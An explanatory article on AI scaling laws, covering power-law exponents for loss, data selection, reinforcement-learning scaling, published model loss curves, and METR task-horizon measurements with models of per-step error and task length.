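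According to *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024), no learner can guarantee that error falls faster than exponentially. The paper also examines the simplest strategy, outputting any rule that fits the examples, and finds a fourth possible rate, log(n)/n, which is about 14 times 1/n at a million examples. So even in theory, a better method can change the shape of the error curve as well as its height.

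### Why neural networks follow power laws

The error of neural networks often follows power laws with exponents far below 0.5. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan offered an explanation in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). They treat the network as fitting a smooth surface over a space of possible inputs. The dimension of this space, d, is the number of ways inputs can actually vary, which is far smaller than the number of pixels in a picture or words in a text.

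A network with N parameters can divide the space into a number of cells proportional to N, and fit a simple function within each one. The argument then takes three steps:

- The width of a cell, s, shrinks as N^(−1/d), because shrinking the cells means dividing the space more finely in all d directions.
- A straight-line fit to a smooth curve misses by an amount proportional to s².
- The loss depends on the square of the miss, so it falls as s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

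The exponent is 1 with four dimensions and about 0.076 with 53, and researchers measured the latter value for language models. In this theory, error falls slowly when the data vary in many ways. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement with the formula on artificial data whose dimension they controlled, but the dimension of real text is hard to determine. Other theories also produce power laws, for instance by assuming that a model learns separate skills in order, starting with the most common.

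If the dimension theory is right, the exponent depends mainly on the data, so a better-designed network will not change it much, but choosing the data differently might. In the alloy example, picking each new temperature in the middle of the remaining gap halves the gap every time, so twenty samples chosen this way do as much as about a million random ones.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). As a dataset of randomly collected examples grows, new examples become more redundant, so a network learns less from each one. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples by difficulty and discarded many of them. In a simplified mathematical model, a good ranking made error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, rather than as a power law. It was best to keep hard examples when data was plentiful and easy ones when it was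 scarce. Error also fell faster than a power law in real image classifiers, although most of the ten ranking methods they tried on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, worked poorly.

The saving is smaller than it first appears, because a developer needs a larger collection to choose the best examples from and has to rank it first. Still, better data has helped language models a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each. At that size, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and the newer models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

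Patel and Han doubt that filtering helps large models as much as small ones. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one has room for almost any text. Strict filtering also forces a developer to repeat the same text many times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Nobody has yet shown that choosing data makes the loss of a frontier language model fall exponentially.

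### The scaling laws of language models

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in each resource as long as the others were plentiful. The exponent for compute, when used as efficiently as possible, was 0.050, and the power law held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

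The cost of halving the loss follows from the exponent. If compute grows by a factor k, the loss falls to k^(−0.05) of its old value. Setting this equal to one half gives

k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

With a scaling exponent of 0.05, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. That figure is very sensitive to the exponent. It falls to about 100,000 times with an exponent of 0.06 and rises to about 5 million times with 0.045. If compute grew fourfold a year and methods never improved, a millionfold increase would take ten years.

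Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised these laws in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The first term is the irreducible error of their test text, and the others are the costs of having a finite model and finite data.

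The exponents look much larger than those of 2020, mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues separated out the irreducible error, which no amount of resources can remove. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted the whole loss. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the two exponents combine into 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

| Study | Resource | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the error | Range tested |
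|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole loss | Compute | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times | eight orders of magnitude |
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole loss | Parameters | 0.076 | about 9,000 times | up to 1.5 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole loss | Data | 0.095 | about 1,500 times | 22 million to 23 billion tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, reducible part | Parameters | 0.34 | 8 times | 70 million to 16 billion |
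| Hoffmann and colleagues, reducible part | Data | 0.28 | 12 times | 5 to 500 billion tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, reducible part | Compute | 0.15 | about 90 times | follows from the two rows above |

The parameter and data rows from Hoffmann and colleagues each refer only to the term in the loss formula that the resource controls. Chinchilla, the model they built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss under the formula is about 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. No amount of compute could halve the total loss, because half of 1.94 is less than the irreducible part. Halving the remaining 0.25 would take about 90 times the compute.

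The million-fold figure is therefore correctly calculated from the 2020 exponent, but it extends the curve well past where a floor would flatten it. It also makes progress on the removable errors look slower than it is. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 90-fold increase takes less than two years.

The floor is hard to measure because a high floor with a steep decline and a low floor with a gentle one can fit the same points almost equally well. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82 and a combined exponent of about 0.18. Halving the reducible part would then take about 50 times the compute, rather than 90. The loss also doesn't show whether a model near the floor has learned almost everything useful in a text or still lacks a few rare and valuable abilities.

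### Board games

Games give a cleaner test because their rules are exact and a program can generate as much practice as needed. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained systems modelled on AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

As training compute increased, performance on every board barely changed at first, then rose steadily and levelled off at perfect play. During the steady rise, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three.

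A rating that rises by equal steps for equal multiples of compute follows a logarithmic law, as in Barak's claim about AI systems in general. Measured as the share of games lost, the same results follow a power law once losses are rare. A tenfold increase in compute that adds 500 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(500/400), or about 18, which gives the power law an exponent of about 1.25. That increase turns a 10% loss rate into 0.6%, while an exponent of 0.05 would leave it at 8.9%.

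Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so by that rule a 9×9 board takes nearly 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 one. An AI could improve steeply at each task and still need enormous resources to move up to harder ones. Jones also found that training compute could replace compute spent on search during a game. Ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less search for the same strength.

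Hex is a favourable case for fast gains because it has perfect feedback, no irreducible error and few rules. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs shares some of these features, but running a company has almost none of them. Still, the experiments show that the exponent of 0.05 for text prediction does not apply to every task, and that the exponent can be 25 times larger on others.

### Adding memory without adding compute

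Memory and compute usually grow together, since a model with more parameters does more arithmetic for each token, but Hoffmann's formula can separate them in theory. If Chinchilla had unlimited parameters but the same 1.4 trillion tokens, its loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.85. Unlimited memory would remove about a third of the reducible error, and the rest would be due to limited data.

With training compute held fixed, a larger model must train on less data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla, but trained on only 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, and Chinchilla beat it on most benchmarks. Gopher's extra parameters made it worse because they took up compute that would have been better used to train on more data.

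Some designs avoid this trade-off by using only a small part of their memory at a time. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), William Fedus and colleagues at Google split parts of a model into many "experts" and sent each token to just one of them. This let the number of parameters grow while the arithmetic per token stayed about the same, and the models reached a given quality up to seven times faster.

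In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues at Meta gave language models a large table of learned entries, from which the models look up a few for each token. With up to 128 billion parameters in the table, these models outperformed ordinary ones trained with more than twice the compute. The improvement was largest on questions about facts, as one would expect from a better store of information.

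The other form of memory is the context, which is the text a model can process at once. Wenhan Xiong and colleagues at Meta measured how loss falls with longer contexts in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023). They fitted a power law plus a constant, in which each doubling of the context cut the reducible part of the loss by about 30%, an exponent of about 0.5. This decline is steep, but it applies to a small part of the total loss, and longer contexts also require more compute.

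More memory therefore helps a lot when a system is short of memory, but little once something else limits it. A developer who got ten times more memory but no more compute would probably get a model that knew more facts. There is less evidence that the model would reason much better.

### Ord's case that scaling is unimpressive

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox* that the gains described by the scaling laws are tiny for the resources involved. He finds the laws' regularity impressive but thinks enthusiasts misread them as proof that scaling works extremely well. The paradox is that models still became far more useful, partly because developers spent enormously more and partly because small drops in loss accompanied large changes in what models could do.

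Ord made a similar argument about the methods that drove progress after 2024. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, which takes more inference compute (the compute used to run a model). They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two charts OpenAI had published showing the accuracy of o1, its first reasoning model, on a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Raising accuracy from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times more inference compute, or roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. The same improvement therefore took twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement-learning compute as in inference compute. Ord estimated that a gain like the one between successive GPT generations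 would require about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute.

Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because it provides little feedback. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, a passage of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 corrections. A reinforcement-learning attempt of the same length may provide only a single right-or-wrong signal. The drawback of extra thinking at inference is that the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model.

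Ord expected the easy gains from scaling up reinforcement learning to run out. Early reasoning models used so little of it that a 10,000-fold increase was affordable. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by more than nine.

The comparison is open to several objections. It relies on two charts of one model on one test. Test percentages also have no natural scale, so going from 20% to 80% might be a small or large step depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Finally, irreducible error makes pretraining look less efficient than it is, as Hoffmann's formula shows.

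More seriously, Ord's figures describe fixed methods. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement-learning experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). As compute increased, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve: it rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off towards a ceiling. Many details of the method changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but some choices raised the ceiling. A forecast based on one early method could therefore easily be too pessimistic.

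Training methods have also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a common scale by combining their results on many tests, and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. With an exponent of 0.05, five times the compute would lower the loss by about 8%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than more compute.

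Ord's description of raw compute fits this record fairly well. The prediction that progress would become unaffordable fits it less well, because developers found ways to improve their models without paying for a million times more compute. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how much more they can gain from better methods.

### Do better methods change the exponent?

A better method can reduce the compute needed for a given result by the same factor at every scale, for example to a third. Or it can raise the exponent, so that the saving grows as models get larger. Suppose a new method raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 and starts out level with the old one. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the old method would need four times as much compute as the new one to match it. After a millionfold increase, it would need 16 times as much.

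For years most of the evidence favoured constant savings. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better models had lower errors, but the slopes of their learning curves did not appear to change. The dimension theory also predicts this, since a new network does not change the data.

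Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and found that they accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding other innovations from published work still left the total under 100.

Much of the missing efficiency came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The study trained both at a range of sizes and fitted power laws after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at an adjusted loss of 3.4, 29 times less at 2.5, and about 77 times less at the largest scales in use in 2017. Extending these curves to modern training runs brought the total explained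 gain to nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

The reason is probably that LSTMs have limited memory. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words. An LSTM compresses everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can use the earlier text directly. Larger models can make more use of distant context, so the fixed-size summary limits large LSTMs more than small ones.

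The savings from the other changes that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested looked constant. Using Adam instead of SGD as the training procedure gave about the same saving at every scale, and so did replacing an early transformer with a modern one. The study therefore supports both positions to some extent, because ordinary improvements seem to shift the curve, while one exceptional improvement made it steeper.

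Patel and Han's results are consistent with this. Their gains from data and models multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, much less than Epoch AI's sixfold figure. They worked with small models, where savings that grow with scale would hardly appear. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI uses different tests and includes gains from reinforcement learning. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to models were valuable because they made huge training runs possible, which a test of efficiency at a fixed small scale cannot detect.

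If automated researchers discovered another change as important as the transformer, its value would increase with every new data centre, and small experiments might not reveal it. But if the efficiency gains of the past decade depended on growing compute, estimates that extend the past rate of algorithmic progress would be too high for AI systems improving software on a fixed stock of chips.

### Prediction error as a yardstick

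Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess how the loss of the best models had changed, because companies kept the figures secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), then published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that companies use them as a common measure of progress. Pachocki argued that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data.

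Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity, another name for the usual loss, is measured on text the model has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to that number. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as somebody guessing a coin toss.

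*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probabilities these models gave the correct token were therefore about 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%. Nobody could have predicted from these numbers alone that a model at 47% would produce new mathematics.

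Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models that OpenAI had measured on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier pace and a little over five months at the later one.

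On the fast view, we would expect an acceleration like this if AI had begun to speed up its own development. The blogger gw argues for a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems all at once. OpenAI could then apply the ideas it had accumulated and use the larger data centres it had built in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

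A rough calculation supports gw. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is a fall of 23% in about four years. With an exponent of 0.05, this would take about 200 times more effective compute, while twelvefold annual growth would have supplied about 20,000 times more. The later models may therefore have been catching up with the old trend. But 0.05 is an exponent for web text, and the one for OpenAI's code might be quite different. Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody can tell whether the exponent changed or OpenAI used more resources.

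The measurement might also be at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) explains that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, partly because recent models have trained on more code and would therefore predict code better. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with openly available models and found that scores on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together. This weakens Ord's worry about code, although OpenAI's models could behave differently.

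Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures.

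| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

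Ivanov estimated how much models improve at a fixed loss. Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he found that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same log-perplexity. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore did not show up in the loss. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

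Kaplan also objected to using loss as a limit because companies could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. They might also shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Since each company measures loss on its own text, outsiders can compare the shapes of the loss curves but not their heights.

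The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster but two broad indices of capability showed no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, hypothesise that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model that gains a lot from thinking at length can score well despite a mediocre loss, and its successor may predict text much better without improving as much on tests. Testing this hypothesis would require companies to publish loss, training compute and scores at several lengths of thinking for the same models.

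## What a lower error rate makes possible

A small fall in error can bring a large gain in ability because long jobs consist of many steps, and one bad step often spoils the result. An AI that gets 99 steps in 100 right will usually fail at a job with 100 steps.

### When one mistake ruins the task

Suppose an AI gets each step wrong with probability e, its mistakes are independent of one another, and any mistake is fatal. It then completes a task of n steps with probability

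(1 − e)^n

Setting this to one half gives the length that it completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

The approximation works because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when the error rate e is small. An AI with a 1% error rate per step completes a 69-step task half the time, and one with a 0.1% error rate completes a 693-step task half the time. The increase in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a graph of test scores, but it lets the AI do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

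| Error per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps an AI has a 50% chance of completing, whatever the starting rate. The growth looks explosive only when plotted against accuracy. At 97%, 98% and 99% accuracy, the AI completes 23, 34 and 69 steps half the time. If the error rate halves once a year, the number of steps doubles once a year. Irreducible error limits this growth, because an AI whose error rate can never fall below 0.05% will never complete more than about 1,400 steps half the time.

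### METR's task horizons

Real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so researchers need another measure of length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. An AI's 50% task horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its success rate is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time for each task. The AI gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the logarithm of human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses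 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI typically finishes them several times faster.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured many of the models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The last row below comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

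| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

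With the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, it was 165 days since 2023, so part of the apparent speed depends on which tasks METR includes.

The best models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still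 improving exponentially.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, a possibility that remains untested.

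The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the relation between the two and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 came from models moving through this easier range.

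### Ord's half-life

If the simple model is right, METR's results should show success rates falling exponentially as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The 50% horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. An AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

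The curve fitted METR's data about as well as the one METR had used, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The curve also predicts that the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

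As a result, dependable work comes later than impressive demonstrations. Ord calculated that, with a doubling time of seven months, an AI would be 99% reliable on tasks of a given length about four years after it first succeeded at them half the time. With a doubling time of 131 days, the delay would be a little over two years. METR has not tested this prediction, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

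Human performance doesn't fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on METR's 90-minute tasks, so a constant rate would give them a 25% chance of success at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. They still succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. Ord's essay gives the twelve-hour prediction as 6.25%, but doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the mismatch is larger than he stated. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also warned that the graph combines results from people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

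### Tasks that fail every time

A constant failure rate also implies that success on any one task depends on chance. In one estimate, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it should succeed between 40% and 63% of the time. If it tries each task six times, all six attempts should have the same result on only 3% to 7% of tasks. But GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third.

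Tasks of the same length evidently vary widely in difficulty, which can distort the curve of success rate against task length. Suppose an AI fails at 0.1% of the steps in half its tasks and at 10% of the steps in the other half. It completes 67% of ten-step tasks. A constant error rate fitted to that figure would predict 2% at 100 steps, but the AI completes 45%, because nearly all the failures are in the hard half. Anyone looking only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the AI's error rate falls as a task goes on.

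By 2026 Ord had dropped the half-life, concluding that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes this and shows that horizon curves cannot support it. The later analyses used a more flexible formula, in which an AI with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

0.5^((t / h)^k)

A k of 1 gives Ord's original curve, and a smaller k means the failure rate appears to fall during the task. One analysis estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 0.1% if k is 1, 3% if it is 0.7 and 20% if it is 0.37. But Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve with k below 1 even if the failure rate within every task is constant or rising.

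Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, four successes in a row are as likely as one success at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the horizon for one. In METR's data it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6 and a failure rate that rises as the task goes on.

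That conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models. Doubling the number of steps a model had to do lowered its accuracy on the shared first steps every time, so long tasks may be harder from the start. The main cause seemed to be the longer lists in the model's instructions.

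The benefit of a lower error rate depends partly on k. If the failure rate halves throughout a task, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 2.7 when k is 0.7, 2 when k is 1 and 1.5 when k is 1.6. More importantly, an AI that fails at the same task six times out of six probably lacks some ability the task requires, and making fewer slips elsewhere won't help.

### Long execution and self-correction

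*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated slips from missing ability by giving language models all the knowledge and planning that a task needed. Each model received a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. Most models did this almost perfectly at first and then got worse, but larger models lasted for many more turns. Most of the benefit of size was not visible in scores on a single step.

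The failure rate was not constant, however. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and models made more mistakes when it contained more. Making the models larger did not remove this effect. The effect would make no difference in Ord's model, where the first mistake ends the task, but it matters a great deal in work where someone could still repair the damage.

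Letting a model think at length before each answer greatly reduced the effect of earlier mistakes. In thinking mode, the open model Qwen3 had fairly stable accuracy at turn 100 regardless of the mistakes in its record. Thinking also let models carry out more steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000.

The obvious objection to the whole approach is that competent people make mistakes constantly and fix them. Suppose an AI notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes. Its effective failure rate is then e × (1 − c), and the length it completes half the time becomes

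n ≈ 0.69 / (e × (1 − c))

An AI that errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, the same as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs nothing. If it learns to repair 99% of its mistakes, it can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons for longer horizons, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better use of tools.

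Asking a model to reconsider can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. If the AI that repairs 90% of its mistakes also ruins 0.5% of its correct steps, it completes only 116 steps. If it ruins 1% of them, it completes 63, fewer than the 69 it would complete without checking. Self-correction therefore works best when something outside the model reveals the mistake, such as a program that crashes or a proof checker that rejects a line.

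### Horizons set beside text-prediction loss

The constant-failure model lets us compare horizons with scaling laws. If the error per step falls as a power law in effective compute with exponent a, the horizon grows as the a-th power of effective compute. The first three rows below are based on effective compute growing twelvefold a year, as in Epoch AI's estimates, and the others give METR's measurements.

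| Source of the figure | Growth of horizon per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.05, as for the whole loss | 1.13 times | 5.6 years |
| Exponent 0.15, as for the reducible loss | 1.45 times | 1.9 years |
| Exponent 0.5 | 3.5 times | 204 days |
| Measured since 2019 | 3.6 times | 196 days |
| Measured since 2023 | 6.9 times | 131 days |
| Measured since 2024 | 17 times | 89 days |

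If errors per step had fallen as slowly as text-prediction loss, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would have grown to about 5 minutes by February 2026, but it grew to about 12 hours. Matching the growth since 2023 would take an exponent of about 0.8, which is closer to the 1.25 for losing at Hex than to any exponent measured on text.

The gap is too large for measurement error to explain, so it refutes the argument that abilities must grow slowly because loss falls slowly. The scaling laws may still be right, because most of the tokens that count towards the loss hardly affect whether a task succeeds. For example, a program of 1,000 tokens might have 980 that could have been written in many ways, with a loss of 0.9 each, and 20 that must be exactly right, with a loss of 0.05 each. Such a program works 37% of the time. If the loss on the 20 crucial tokens halves, it works 61% of the time, but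 the average loss over all 1,000 tokens falls by less than 0.1%.

Much of the growth also came from things the loss does not measure, including reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better tools. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

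The gap also doesn't show that AI is already speeding up its own development. If errors fell by the same proportion every year, people on the slow side would expect the horizon to double at regular intervals. The shorter doubling times since 2024 are consistent with a feedback loop, but a one-time gain from reinforcement learning would look the same for a few years. METR found that an exponential fitted better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, but only for models released before April 2025, and most of the acceleration came later.

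### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the accuracy of different versions of GPT-3 on simple arithmetic stayed near zero through several tenfold increases in training compute, then rose sharply.

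Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring made abilities seem to appear suddenly. For example, a sum counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They could also make image-recognition networks seem to gain sudden abilities by scoring them as strictly. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two strict scoring rules.

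In the constant-failure model, an AI with a 3.2% error rate per step completes a 100-step task 4% of the time, and one with a 0.32% error rate completes it 73% of the time. Both results lie on the same smooth decline in error, but a test that records only complete successes makes the AI appear to go from useless to useful.

Scoring may not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models stayed near chance on some tests until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A missing part would explain this better than a long chain of steps would.

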